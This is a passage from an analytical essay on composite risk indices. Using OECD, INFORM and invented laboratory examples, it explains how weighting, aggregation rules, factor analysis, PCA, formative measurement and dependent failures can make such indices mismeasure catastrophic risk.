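| Method | Weight of patents | Weight of university enrolment in science and engineering | South Korea | Singapore | Norway |
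|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 12.5% | 12.5% | 5th | 8th | 12th |
| Factor analysis | 17% | 17% | 5th | 11th | 9th |
| Experts divide 100 points | 11% | 18% | 4th | 6th | 13th |
| Experts compare pairs | 9% | 25% | 2nd | 6th | 16th |

Finland came first every time, but Norway ranged from 9th to 16th on the same data. The OECD concludes that weights are essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them.

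Choosing equal weights is also a judgement, because it treats a full-scale change in any component as worth the same as a full-scale change in any other. The OECD suspects that builders sometimes use equal weights because they have no evidence for anything else. Equal weights can also unintentionally produce a lopsided index. If four indicators describe accidents and one describes deliberate misuse, accidents get 80% of the total weight.

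Two indicators may also measure nearly the same thing, and then the index counts it twice. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. A builder could reduce the weight of both, or decide that they describe different things and leave the weights alone. The correlation alone doesn't show which choice is right.

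### The aggregation rule

An arithmetic mean allows full compensation, meaning that a good value on one component can make up for a bad value on another. The OECD illustrates this with two imaginary countries scored on four indicators. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although their living conditions would be very different.

The usual alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the components instead of adding them:

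index = I₁^w₁ × I₂^w₂ × … × I_Q^w_Q

With equal weights, the first country now scores 2.14 and the second still scores 6. The geometric mean favours balance because a low value on one component pulls the whole product down. This makes it attractive for an index of things people want more of, such as income and health.

In a risk index, high values are bad, so the same property has the opposite effect. Suppose system A scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two components of risk, and system B scores 0.45 on both. The arithmetic mean ranks A as riskier, and the geometric mean ranks B as riskier. Which ranking is right depends on what the components stand for. Suppose they are the probabilities, *a* and *b*, of two independent routes to harm, such as an accident and a deliberate attack. The probability that at least one of them happens is then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is higher for A, so the arithmetic mean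 ranks the two systems correctly in this case.

| Rule | System A | System B | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.45 | B |
| At least one of two independent routes | 0.91 | 0.70 | A |

The geometric mean can be appropriate, though, when harm requires two independent steps, such as stealing a pathogen and then releasing it. The probability that both happen is a × b, which is 0.09 for A and about 0.20 for B. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of this product, so it ranks systems in the same order. If a and b are instead the probabilities of separate harmful events, the arithmetic mean ranks systems by the expected number of events, a + b, which is 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B.

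Choosing an aggregation rule therefore requires an assumption about how harm occurs, and measuring the components more carefully cannot supply it. Scenario estimates need a similar assumption, but it is easier to see. Carlsmith multiplied his credences because all six steps have to happen, and the experts in the invented case could add their probabilities because their scenarios were mutually exclusive.

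The wrong rule can also direct effort towards less useful improvements. Suppose the two components are separate routes to harm, and the developers of system A can reduce either of them by 0.05. Reducing the larger one from 0.9 to 0.85 lowers the real probability of harm from 0.91 to 0.865, while reducing the smaller one from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers it only to 0.905. But if a regulator uses the geometric mean, the developers would get far more credit for the second change, which lowers the index by almost 0.09, than for the first, which lowers it by less than 0.01.

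Components sometimes reinforce one another, and an arithmetic or geometric mean may not describe this well. The OECD cites laboratory experiments in which several air pollutants together did substantially more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects. An additive index assumes no such interactions. This is a strong assumption for catastrophic risks, which Turchin and Denkenberger expect to interact.

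Builders can avoid compensation altogether by comparing systems two at a time and adding up the weights of the components on which each is worse. The weights then express importance because the size of a difference no longer counts, but ignoring size loses a lot of information. Systems A and B would tie under equal weights, since each is worse on one component. With three systems, the comparisons may also form a circle, with the first riskier than the second, the second riskier than the third, and the third riskier than the first. The OECD links these difficulties to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which implies that no perfect aggregation rule exists.

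### INFORM's rule and the reason for it

UN agencies, donors, non-governmental organisations and research institutions began work on INFORM in 2012. Its purpose, according to the Joint Research Centre (2014), is to identify countries that are likely to need international help in a humanitarian crisis. Each country gets a score from 0 to 10 on three dimensions, with higher scores for worse conditions. "Hazard and exposure" covers events such as earthquakes and wars and the people in their path. "Vulnerability" covers social and economic weakness, and "lack of coping capacity" covers weak institutions and infrastructure. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

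risk = (hazard and exposure)^⅓ × (vulnerability)^⅓ × (lack of coping capacity)^⅓

The Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology* justifies multiplying the three dimensions on the grounds that risk should be zero if any of them is zero. For example, a tropical cyclone poses no risk if it strikes an area where nobody lives, or if the country can cope with it perfectly. Under this rule, a humanitarian crisis requires every condition to be present, as does the theft and release of a pathogen.

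Japan shows the effect of this choice. It has the highest natural hazard score of any country in the 2024 index, 8.3, but its overall risk score is 2.3, which puts it in the "low" class. The overall score is reasonable in an index of which countries will need outside help, since Japan can deal with most earthquakes itself, but it would be a poor guide to how much damage an earthquake there might do.

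Within the dimensions, INFORM's developers sometimes reverse the scores before taking a geometric mean, so that low numbers mean high risk, and then reverse the result. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek explain that the developers wanted to emphasise the higher risks in the data. Without the small constant that the developers add to avoid zeros, this method gives system A a score of 0.70 and system B a score of 0.45. With equal weights, the reversed mean of two components always ranks systems in the same order as the formula for two independent routes to harm. INFORM therefore makes both assumptions, in different places. Both can be reasonable, since either an earthquake or a war may be enough to cause a crisis, but only in a country that is vulnerable to it.

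Disaster specialists estimate damage from scenarios rather than from such an index. GFDRR's *Impact and risk* explains that when the scenarios' probabilities are known, modellers calculate an expected impact per year, much as the experts in the invented case calculated expected deaths.

### Testing the choices by simulation

Defenders of indices can accept all of this and reply that the choices are at least visible. The OECD holds that the lack of an objective way to set weights and aggregation rules does not invalidate an index, provided the whole process is transparent. Anyone who disagrees with a choice can change it and recalculate the index.

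Builders can also do this systematically, through uncertainty analysis. They list the reasonable options at each step, then have a computer calculate the index for thousands of randomly chosen combinations. If a country ranks about 5th in nearly all of them, its position does not depend much on the builder's choices. If it ranks anywhere from 2nd to 16th, the published rank reflects those choices more than the data.

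The OECD ran such an analysis on the Technology Achievement Index for the same 23 countries. It varied the rescaling, the weighting method, the aggregation rule and the expert whose weights it used, and in some runs it dropped an indicator. On average, countries moved almost three places from their published rank. The OECD concludes that the index would not be a robust measure of technological achievement if these options reflected real disagreement among experts.

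The aggregation rule had the largest effect of any single choice, and the rescaling method had almost none. With equal weights, South Korea ranked 5th under an arithmetic mean and 16th under a geometric mean. The rankings were much more stable when the OECD repeated the analysis using only the arithmetic mean. The OECD advises builders to agree on an aggregation rule first, because a robust index is very unlikely if they disagree about it.

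INFORM did much better in a test of this kind. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek recalculated it 5,000 times, and only 17 of the 191 countries most often fell into a different risk class from the published one. However, they varied fewer things: they moved the weights up or down by no more than 25%, tried different ways of filling gaps, and compared two versions of the geometric mean that differed only in the constant added to avoid zeros. They kept the same indicators throughout and never tried an arithmetic mean, although the aggregation rule was the choice that mattered most in the OECD's analysis. The test shows that INFORM is stable for people who already accept its account of how crises happen, but not what would happen to the rankings under another account.

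A reader can replace one of Carlsmith's credences as easily as one of INFORM's weights, so openness is not unique to indices either. An index does have the advantages that outsiders can check its inputs and that its builders apply the same rules to every country or system every year. Using the same rules makes comparisons more consistent, though the rules can still be wrong.

Premise 2 is therefore true of the measurements but doubtful for the index as a whole. PreventionWeb's *Index for risk management* describes INFORM as helping towards an "objective allocation of resources", while Lagüera González and Smallenbroek write of "unavoidable subjectivity" in how developers build an index. Both descriptions are fair if "objective" means that donors apply the same published standard to all countries, but not if it means that the standard came from the data.

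An index can also be stable under simulation without measuring risk well. If all its indicators mainly reflect how rich a country is, they will rank countries in much the same order whatever the weights, even if wealth has little to do with the risk. The OECD agrees that robustness alone is not enough, and considers getting the underlying theory right to be the main challenge.

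## What factor analysis can show about a risk index

According to Premise 3 of the argument for replacement, an index measures the risk if its components pass factor analysis and are independent of one another. Index builders like factor analysis because it uses only the data, so nobody has to judge how much each component matters. But the data usually include only the indicators, not the harm that the index is supposed to be about.

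*Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) traces factor analysis to 1904, when Charles Spearman analysed a group of measures that he thought depended on people's intelligence. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, but if it affects the scores on every test, people who do well on one test should tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis is a way to infer the unobserved ability from the correlations between the scores.

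### The common factor model and its diagnostics

The model behind factor analysis is

x = Λf + ε

Here *x* is the list of indicators and *f* is a shorter list of unobserved variables, called factors. Λ is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each indicator. ε is the part of each indicator that the factors do not explain, including measurement error.

In a one-factor model with every variable rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. Suppose three tests of the same skill have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their correlations should then be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the indicator's variance (a measure of how spread out its values are) that the factor explains, so the factor explains 81% of the variance in the first test and 49% in the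 third. In practice, researchers know the correlations and look for loadings that would produce them.

They also have to decide how many factors to use, which *Risky Business* (2015) describes as the most important decision in factor analysis. Many researchers start with the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Each eigenvalue is the variance of a weighted sum of the indicators, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of indicators. An eigenvalue above 1 therefore means that the weighted sum has more variance than a single indicator. An old rule is to keep one factor for each eigenvalue above 1.

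This rule can keep too many factors, because even unrelated indicators will show some correlation by chance. Parallel analysis generates many sets of random data of the same size as the real data and calculates their eigenvalues. Researchers then keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than about 95% of the corresponding random ones. *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5* (2026), which tests an Arabic version of a personality questionnaire, shows the difference. The fifth eigenvalue was 1.09, which was enough under the old rule but below the 1.33 threshold from random data, so parallel analysis supported four factors. The researchers still used five because the theory behind the questionnaire has five.

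Another common statistic, Cronbach's alpha, summarises how closely a set of indicators agree with one another. For *k* rescaled indicators with an average correlation of *r*,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha rises with the number of indicators as well as with their average correlation. When the average correlation is 0.3, three indicators have an alpha of 0.56 and twenty have an alpha of 0.90. A high alpha may therefore mean only that the index has many indicators.

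Once researchers have chosen a model, they check how well it reproduces the observed correlations. Two widely used measures of fit are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ₀² − df₀)

In these formulas, χ² grows with the gap between the model and the data, and *N* is the number of cases. The degrees of freedom, *df*, are the number of observed relationships left to test the model after researchers estimate its loadings and other unknowns. The terms with a zero describe a baseline model in which no indicators are correlated. If χ² is smaller than *df*, researchers treat χ² − *df* as zero. A perfect fit gives an RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1. *Assessing the factor structure of the Spanish language parent Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire* uses typical limits, accepting an RMSEA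 below 0.08 and a CFI above 0.90.

An index with very few indicators can do well on these measures even if a one-factor model is wrong. Three indicators have three correlations, and a one-factor model has three loadings, so researchers can generally find loadings that match the correlations exactly. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, notes that a one-factor model needs at least four indicators for its fit to be testable. The index in the invented case has only three, as does INFORM if its three dimensions are used as the indicators.

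### How principal component analysis sets weights

Index builders often use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of factor analysis, or treat the two as the same. PCA finds the weighted sum of the indicators that has the greatest variance, then the one that has the greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. *A unified framework of principal component analysis and factor analysis* (2024) explains that factor analysis, unlike PCA, requires a definite model of how the data arise.

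The two methods also differ in their calculations. *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019) explains that PCA uses a correlation table with ones on the diagonal, so all of an indicator's variance counts. Factor analysis replaces the ones with estimates of how much variance each indicator shares with the others. The results are often similar, particularly with many indicators or a lot of shared variance, which helps explain why people confuse the two methods.

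Suppose a regulator wants to rank 100 high-security laboratories by the risk of a catastrophic leak and uses PCA to weight three indicators: the number of experiments a year, the number of staff with access, and the share of airlocks that fail inspection. Busy laboratories have more staff, so the first two indicators have a correlation of 0.8. Airlock failures are unrelated to either.

| Correlation | Experiments | Staff | Airlock failures |
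|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Staff | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Airlock failures | 0 | 0 | 1 |

PCA turns this table into three principal components, meaning three weighted sums of the indicators:

| Principal component | Weight of experiments | Weight of staff | Weight of airlock failures | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.8 | 60% |
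| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Third | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.2 | 7% |

Builders commonly use the first principal component as the index. Here it would explain 60% of the variance and give the airlocks no weight. Two equally busy laboratories would get the same score even if every airlock works in one and half fail in the other. Faulty airlocks may be the most likely way for a pathogen to escape, but the regulator's calculation contains no information about escapes. Cronbach's alpha would also give the regulator a reason to drop the airlocks, since it is 0.52 for all three indicators and 0.89 without the airlocks.

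The weights also depend on which other indicators are in the data. Suppose the regulator adds the share of air filters that fail inspection, which has a correlation of 0.9 with airlock failures and none with the other two indicators. The largest eigenvalue is now 1.9, and the first principal component gives equal weight to airlocks and filters and no weight to experiments or staff. The index now measures how badly the laboratories maintain their equipment instead of how busy they are, even though the laboratories haven't changed.

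The regulator could keep more than one principal component and average them in proportion to the variance they explain. With the original three indicators, averaging the first two components this way gives weights of about 0.42 for experiments, 0.42 for staff and 0.33 for airlocks. The airlocks now count, but their weight still comes from the correlations among the indicators and would be the same if airlocks were irrelevant to leaks.

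### Reflective and formative constructs

The case for relying on correlations depends on the kind of property, or construct, that the index is meant to measure. A reflective construct causes its indicators, as the temperature of a room causes the readings on the thermometers in it. Warming the room raises every reading, but holding a match under one thermometer does not warm the room. The readings should be close to each other, and a thermometer whose reading differs from the rest is probably faulty.

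A formative construct is made up of its indicators or caused by them. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which depends on things like education, income and occupation. *Formative and Reflective Models* (Stenner, Burdick and Stone, 2008) points out that someone who completes four years of college gains status even if their income, job and neighbourhood stay the same. The indicators of a formative construct need not correlate with each other. In the paper's example of life stress, losing a job, getting divorced, being injured and having a death in the family all cause stress, but there is no reason to expect them to happen to the same people. A researcher who dropped bereavement from a stress index because it was uncorrelated with job loss would miss a real source of stress.

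To tell formative from reflective indicators, Bollen and Diamantopoulos (*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, 2017) suggest imagining a change in the indicator and asking whether the construct would probably change as a result. If it would, the indicator is formative. Bollen and Bauldry also use the reverse test, in which the indicators are reflective if a change in the construct should change all of them.

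In the laboratory case, repairing the airlocks would lower the risk of a leak, but lowering that risk by, say, moving the most dangerous pathogen elsewhere would not change the airlocks. Airlock failures are therefore a formative indicator. *Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators* applies the same test to an index of children's exposure to risk. An increase in a mother's substance use could plausibly raise her child's exposure, which supports treating substance use as a formative indicator.

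Other indicators of catastrophic risk are harder to classify. Incident counts look reflective, because a safer laboratory should have fewer incidents to report, while deleting a report does not make the laboratory safer. But they may reflect the rate of ordinary accidents, which need not match the risk of a catastrophic one. Tests of what a technology can do are also reflective, but they reflect capability, which is one of the causes of risk. A real gain in an AI system's capability should raise its scores on several tests, whereas training it on the answers to one test could raise that score without making it more capable.

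The most plausible view is therefore that catastrophic risk as a whole is formative, while some of its causes have reflective indicators. Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk as a set of scenarios, with their probabilities and damage, supports this, because anything that makes a scenario more likely or more harmful adds to the risk. There is no reason to expect the causes of an accidental leak to correlate with the causes of a deliberate theft.

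A single property, such as a poor safety culture, could cause faulty airlocks, missing audits and frequent incidents. Factor analysis might well detect such a property, and a regulator would want to know about it, but it would still be only one cause of the risk. A careful laboratory that works with a highly contagious virus may be more dangerous than a careless one that works with a harmless bacterium.

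A good index of catastrophic risk can fail factor analysis because its components may have little in common apart from their contribution to the harm. Removing components until the index passes would make it worse. In *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, Kruasom (2026) warns against deleting indicators for statistical reasons when the construct's definition includes them.

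### Passing the test without being reflective

An index can also pass a test of fit when it should not. Stenner and colleagues describe a study that used nine yes-or-no facts about each of 490 people on parole, such as whether they had a high school diploma and whether they planned to live with a spouse or children. The researchers fitted a Rasch model, a relative of factor analysis that assumes a single underlying trait. They concluded that the data seemed to fit the model overall, despite serious signs that some items were unstable, and suggested that the trait might be an "ability to successfully complete parole".

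Stenner and colleagues think the facts are much more likely to contribute to success on parole than to be signs of a hidden ability. A diploma, for example, may help someone find work. They argue that the analysis could not have settled the question, because it uses only associations between the items, which do not show what would happen if someone changed one of them.

Bollen and Bauldry's analysis of a health survey is more favourable to statistical testing. They used the answers of 483 Americans surveyed in 1991 to study "perceived health", a person's own view of their well-being. The survey asked whether people had been ill enough to see a doctor in the past year, whether they had been in hospital or disabled in the past year or in the four years before, how healthy they considered themselves, and how satisfied they were with their health.

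When Bollen and Bauldry treated all five answers as reflective, meaning as effects of perceived health, the model fitted poorly (CFI 0.82, RMSEA 0.16). They then treated only the two ratings as effects, and the doctor's visits and the periods in hospital or with a disability as causes. This model fitted almost perfectly (CFI 1.00, RMSEA 0.00). Fit statistics can therefore be evidence against a purely reflective model. But Bollen and Bauldry stress that other arrangements might fit equally well, and that no statistical test can show definitively which way the causation runs. They needed the thought experiment about health to choose which models to compare.

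### Weights with the wrong sign

PCA can ignore a cause of harm or, worse, count it as a benefit. *Principal component analysis for constructing socioeconomic composite indicators* (Mazziotta and Pareto, 2024) shows this with a small index of well-being that combines income per person and carbon dioxide emissions per person in seven regions of the world. Income is meant to raise the index and emissions to lower it, so Mazziotta and Pareto reverse the sign of emissions before combining the two.

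Richer regions emit more, and the correlation between income and emissions is 0.95. Reversing the emissions indicator, so that higher values mean lower emissions, changes the correlation to −0.95. The first principal component then has a weight of 0.71 for income and −0.71 for low emissions. Although this component explains 97.7% of the variance, a region that cut its emissions without losing income would fall in the index. North America, which has the highest income and the highest emissions, ranks first.

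Mazziotta and Pareto find the same problem in real health data from the Italian regions. With 15 indicators, PCA treats alcohol consumption as good for health because regions where people drink more also have higher life expectancy. Deaths from dementia and diseases of the nervous system get the wrong sign for a similar reason. Reversing the signs beforehand doesn't help, because PCA takes its signs from the correlations.

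The same thing could easily happen in an index of catastrophic risk. Regulators usually demand the strongest containment from the laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens. Dangerous pathogens and weak containment would then be negatively correlated across laboratories. If those were the only two indicators, PCA would give them opposite signs. If the weight on dangerous pathogens were positive, a laboratory would appear to become safer when its containment deteriorated.

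Mazziotta and Pareto conclude that builders should not use PCA to construct formative indices. In *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, Millimet and Paloyo (2026) argue more broadly that choosing an index is not neutral data processing. They study regressions that use an index in place of something unobserved to estimate how several variables are related to an outcome. They prove that no weighted-sum index can guarantee that the estimates for every variable approach the true values as the data grow. Using data from the 2024 US election, they find that conclusions can depend on which index the researcher chooses. They add that leaving an indicator out of a formative index amounts to giving it a weight of zero, the weight PCA gave the airlocks.

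### The case against formative measurement

Many measurement specialists would object to calling catastrophic risk a formative construct. According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (2018), most authors on the subject now reject formative measurement, and Bollen and Diamantopoulos subtitled their defence of it "A Minority Report". Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, advise researchers to choose reflective measures whenever possible.

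Edwards argues that a score combining different things is ambiguous, like a survey question that asks a manager for one rating of an employee's work, dedication and helpfulness. Edwards also objects that formative models treat the indicators as free of error, although people misreport even their income. And if a construct is only the sum of its indicators, the indicators cannot cause it, because a thing's parts are not separate from it.

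He also warns against calling a construct formative to excuse bad indicators. Indicators may disagree because the construct is formative or because the indicators are bad. If an index fails factor analysis, its builder therefore cannot defend it just by calling the construct formative, and has to explain how each component contributes to the harm.

These criticisms weaken the case for a single risk index, but they do not support premise 3. Edwards recommends either keeping the dimensions separate or finding direct measures of the general construct. For socioeconomic status, he mentions asking people how high they are on the social ladder. The equivalent for catastrophic risk would be to ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, the kind of judgement the index was supposed to replace. Keeping the dimensions separate would give the regulator a score each for pathogens, maintenance and the amount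 of work, but no overall figure.

The objection about parts and causes is also weaker here than for socioeconomic status. The chance of a leak is a separate quantity that the state of the airlocks and filters affects, along with other conditions the regulator has not listed. The weights in a risk index can therefore be right or wrong, so they ought to rest on evidence about how much each condition affects the risk.

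### Samples without a catastrophe

A regulator might try to estimate the weights from data on what actually causes harm. Bollen and Bauldry write the model for this as

η = α + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

where η is the construct, α is a constant, each γ is the effect of one cause, and ζ covers the causes that are missing from the list. Researchers can do little to estimate the effects unless they also observe something that η influences. With one such outcome they can estimate the effects, and with two they can usually test the model as well. An insurer could do this for house fires, because many houses burn every year.

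None of the regulator's 100 laboratories has caused a catastrophe, so the regulator has no data on the outcome that matters. It could estimate the weights from minor infections among staff instead, but Edwards, drawing on the sociologist David Heise, explains that this method produces the index that best predicts the chosen outcome. An index based on minor infections might give a high weight to careless needle handling and a low weight to whatever would allow an infection to spread outside the laboratory.

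Bollen and Bauldry would reply that if the indicators are causes of a single construct, their weights should stay roughly the same whichever outcome researchers use. If the weights change by more than chance and differences of scale can explain, the model is wrong. This check is useful for perceived health. For leaks, the regulator could compare the weights across several kinds of minor accident, but could not find out whether they hold for a catastrophic one.

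Factor analysis and PCA also cannot use an indicator that has the same value in every case, because it has no variance and no correlations. Suppose that none of the 100 laboratories could detect a leak within a day. Slow detection might be the main reason that a leak would turn into a pandemic, but neither method could take it into account. The number of staff varies a great deal between laboratories, and Edwards notes that an indicator with a wide spread tends to dominate a weighted sum. Rescaling removes this effect, but it cannot give any weight to a danger that all the laboratories share.

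For the same reason, a large share of explained variance is not evidence that an index captures most of the risk. The 60% in the laboratory example is a share of the variance in three indicators across 100 laboratories, none of which had had a catastrophe. A new hazard could make every laboratory ten times more dangerous without changing that figure.

### Finding redundant and mislabelled indicators

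Factor analysis is more useful for checking the parts of an index than for approving the whole. It can show the regulator that experiments and staff numbers carry much of the same information, so giving both full weight may count the amount of work twice. Mazziotta and Pareto also recommend PCA for finding redundant indicators, but add that indicators of a formative construct are not redundant if each defines a different part of it.

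Factor analysis can also show that an indicator is mislabelled. Suppose the regulator has five indicators of poor maintenance, and one of them, the number of repairs a year, has a high loading on the factor for the amount of work and almost none on the factor for maintenance. The number of repairs probably shows how much equipment a laboratory uses, not how poorly the equipment is maintained. AI safety benchmarks may have a similar problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites research finding that models' rankings on many of these benchmarks closely follow their general capability.

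These checks work best on a group of indicators that are supposed to reflect the same thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) takes this approach to an AI safety score that averages five benchmarks, looking for a single construct in one of the component datasets rather than in the average. If the repair count fails such a check, the regulator has a good reason to remove it from the maintenance group. But the regulator has no reason to remove airlocks from the index just because they don't correlate with staff numbers, since nobody included them to measure how busy a laboratory is.

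## What it means for components to be independent

Premise 3 also requires the components of an index to be independent of one another. People use "independent" for at least four different properties, and an index can have one without the others. The table shows how each property could fail in an index that ranks laboratories by the risk of a catastrophic leak or theft.

| Property | Example of failure |
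|---|---|
| Indicators are uncorrelated | Busy laboratories have more staff |
| No indicator counts the same thing twice | The index includes last year's accidents and also the accidents of the past five years |
| The trade-off between two components does not depend on a third | Accidental leaks matter more, compared with thefts, if the laboratory is in a city |
| Failures are probabilistically independent | One power cut disables both the airlocks and the air filters |

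A table of correlations between indicators can show only whether the first property holds.

### Uncorrelated indicators

Uncorrelated indicators have no shared variance for factor analysis to explain. Their Cronbach's alpha is 0 and every eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1, so PCA gives no basis for preferring one set of weights to another. Premise 3 therefore contradicts itself if it requires the same indicators to share a factor and to be uncorrelated.

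The two requirements are consistent if indicators correlate within each factor but the factors do not correlate with each other. For example, indicators of maintenance should correlate with each other, and so should indicators of staff training, but the maintenance factor and the training factor should be uncorrelated. However, uncorrelated factors are easy to obtain, because researchers can choose a method that produces them from almost any data.

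The method is orthogonal rotation. Many tables of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well, so researchers "rotate" the factors to find a table that is easy to interpret. In an orthogonal rotation they consider only factors that are uncorrelated with one another, whereas an oblique rotation allows the factors to correlate.

Suppose a regulator has three indicators of maintenance and three of training. Each loads 0.8 on its own factor, and the two factors have a correlation of 0.5 because laboratories with bigger budgets do better at both. The indicators then correlate at 0.64 within each group and 0.32 between groups. A model with two uncorrelated factors gives exactly the same correlations if each indicator loads about 0.77 on its own factor and 0.21 on the other. The regulator could truthfully report that the factors in this model are uncorrelated, but a budget cut would still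 make both maintenance and training worse.

Two variables can be strongly related even if the real correlation between them is zero. For example, accidents might be most common in laboratories with very little work, where staff are out of practice, and in those with far too much. The correlation between workload and accidents could then be zero, even though workload has a large effect.

### Double counting and trade-offs

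Whether an index counts something twice depends on what its indicators mean. An index that includes both the probability of a leak and the expected deaths from leaks counts the probability twice, because the expected deaths already include it. The two components may still be uncorrelated if laboratories with deadlier pathogens have fewer leaks.

Two correlated indicators, however, can each deserve full weight. More experiments mean more chances of an accident, and more staff mean more people who could steal a pathogen, so dropping either indicator as redundant might leave out a separate route to harm.

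An index that adds up its components also needs what decision theorists call preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between any two components stays the same whatever the values of the others. Suppose a stolen pathogen would kill 10,000 people wherever the laboratory is, while an accidental leak would kill 10,000 people in a city but only 1,000 in a remote area. To offset a fall of one percentage point in the chance of a theft, the chance of a leak would have to rise by one point at a city laboratory but by ten points at a remote one.

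Fixed weights cannot be right for both laboratories. A geometric mean has the same problem, because its trade-off between leaks and thefts changes with the levels of those two components but not with the size of the population nearby. The regulator could instead multiply the chance of a leak by the number of people it would kill, do the same for thefts, and add the results. That is a small scenario model, which the regulator would reach by thinking about how leaks and thefts kill people, not by studying correlations.

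### Failures with a common cause

Engineers often protect against a dangerous event with several safeguards, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. Suppose a laboratory has five safeguards against leaks, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 cases. Now add a common cause, meaning one condition that makes several failures more likely together. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a power cut that disables all five safeguards. The probability becomes

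0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%, a thousand times higher.

Someone who tests each safeguard separately could easily miss this. Suppose the 10% failure rate already includes the power cuts, so each safeguard fails only about 9.1% of the time when the power is on. Each safeguard then looks as reliable as it would without a common cause, but adding more safeguards soon stops helping.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause |
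|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% |

Looking at pairs of safeguards would not help much either, because the correlation between the failures of any two is only about 0.09, which many analysts would treat as negligible. An index that averages the five failure rates would be 0.10 with or without the common cause. If the laboratory halved the chance of a power cut but the safeguards' own faults kept each failure rate at 10%, the chance of a disaster would roughly halve and the index would not change.

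Correlation across laboratories is different from dependence within a laboratory. The failure rates of airlocks and filters may be uncorrelated across laboratories, even if a power cut would disable both in every laboratory. Or the two rates may be correlated because rich laboratories buy better equipment, even though the airlocks and filters in any one laboratory fail for unrelated reasons.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes a real case of many failures with one cause. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, the sea rose above the flood defences in some areas. In others, the defences collapsed at water levels they should have withstood, because the soil under them was weaker than engineers had expected. The comparison with the five safeguards is only partial, because the sections of a levee are not backups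 for each other. But the storm strained them all at once, so an estimate of the risk that treated the breaches as independent would have been far too low.

Failures are also dependent when one causes another. *Managing a portfolio of risks* (Keisler and Linkov, 2011) lists both kinds of dependence for NASA's unmanned flights, where components share vulnerabilities and one component's failure can lead to another's.

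### Conditional probabilities in scenarios

Analysts make the same mistake in scenario estimates when they multiply the probabilities of the steps as if the steps were independent. An analyst who treats the five failures as steps and gives each one 10% will put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000. The remedy is to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened, as Carlsmith did.

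If power cuts are part of each safeguard's 10% failure rate, the five conditional probabilities are about 10%, 18%, 59%, 94% and 99%. They multiply to about 1%, the correct answer. The later probabilities are high because each failure is evidence of a power cut. After two failures, a power cut is the more likely explanation, and after three its probability is about 93%.

This remedy depends on the judge knowing about the common cause or suspecting one. Someone who has never thought about the power supply might answer 10% at every step. But someone who does know about it can account for it in the estimate, and a critic can ask why the fifth probability is no higher than the first.

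Ignoring a common cause can make a risk look larger as well as smaller. Suppose either of two events would be a catastrophe, and each has a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 19%. If they share a single cause that always produces both, the chance is only 10%, but both catastrophes would happen together.

### Cox on risk matrices

Correlation between components can make a rating misleading even when it has only two. A risk matrix is a table that gives each combination of frequency and severity categories a rating, such as low, medium or high. Organisations use the ratings to decide which hazards to deal with first. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. If frequency and severity are negatively correlated,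 so that worse hazards are rarer, the ratings can lead to decisions that are worse than random.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his example. Risk is frequency multiplied by severity, and the two are related by

frequency = z − severity

The matrix has two categories on each side. Hazards that are high on both are rated high, hazards that are low on both are rated low, and the rest are medium. Suppose *z* is 0.75 and anything above 0.5 counts as high. These are three of the possible hazards:

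| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | low | 0.135 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.15 | medium | 0.090 |

With these numbers, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. Using the ratings to pick the larger risk from a medium and a low hazard would always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

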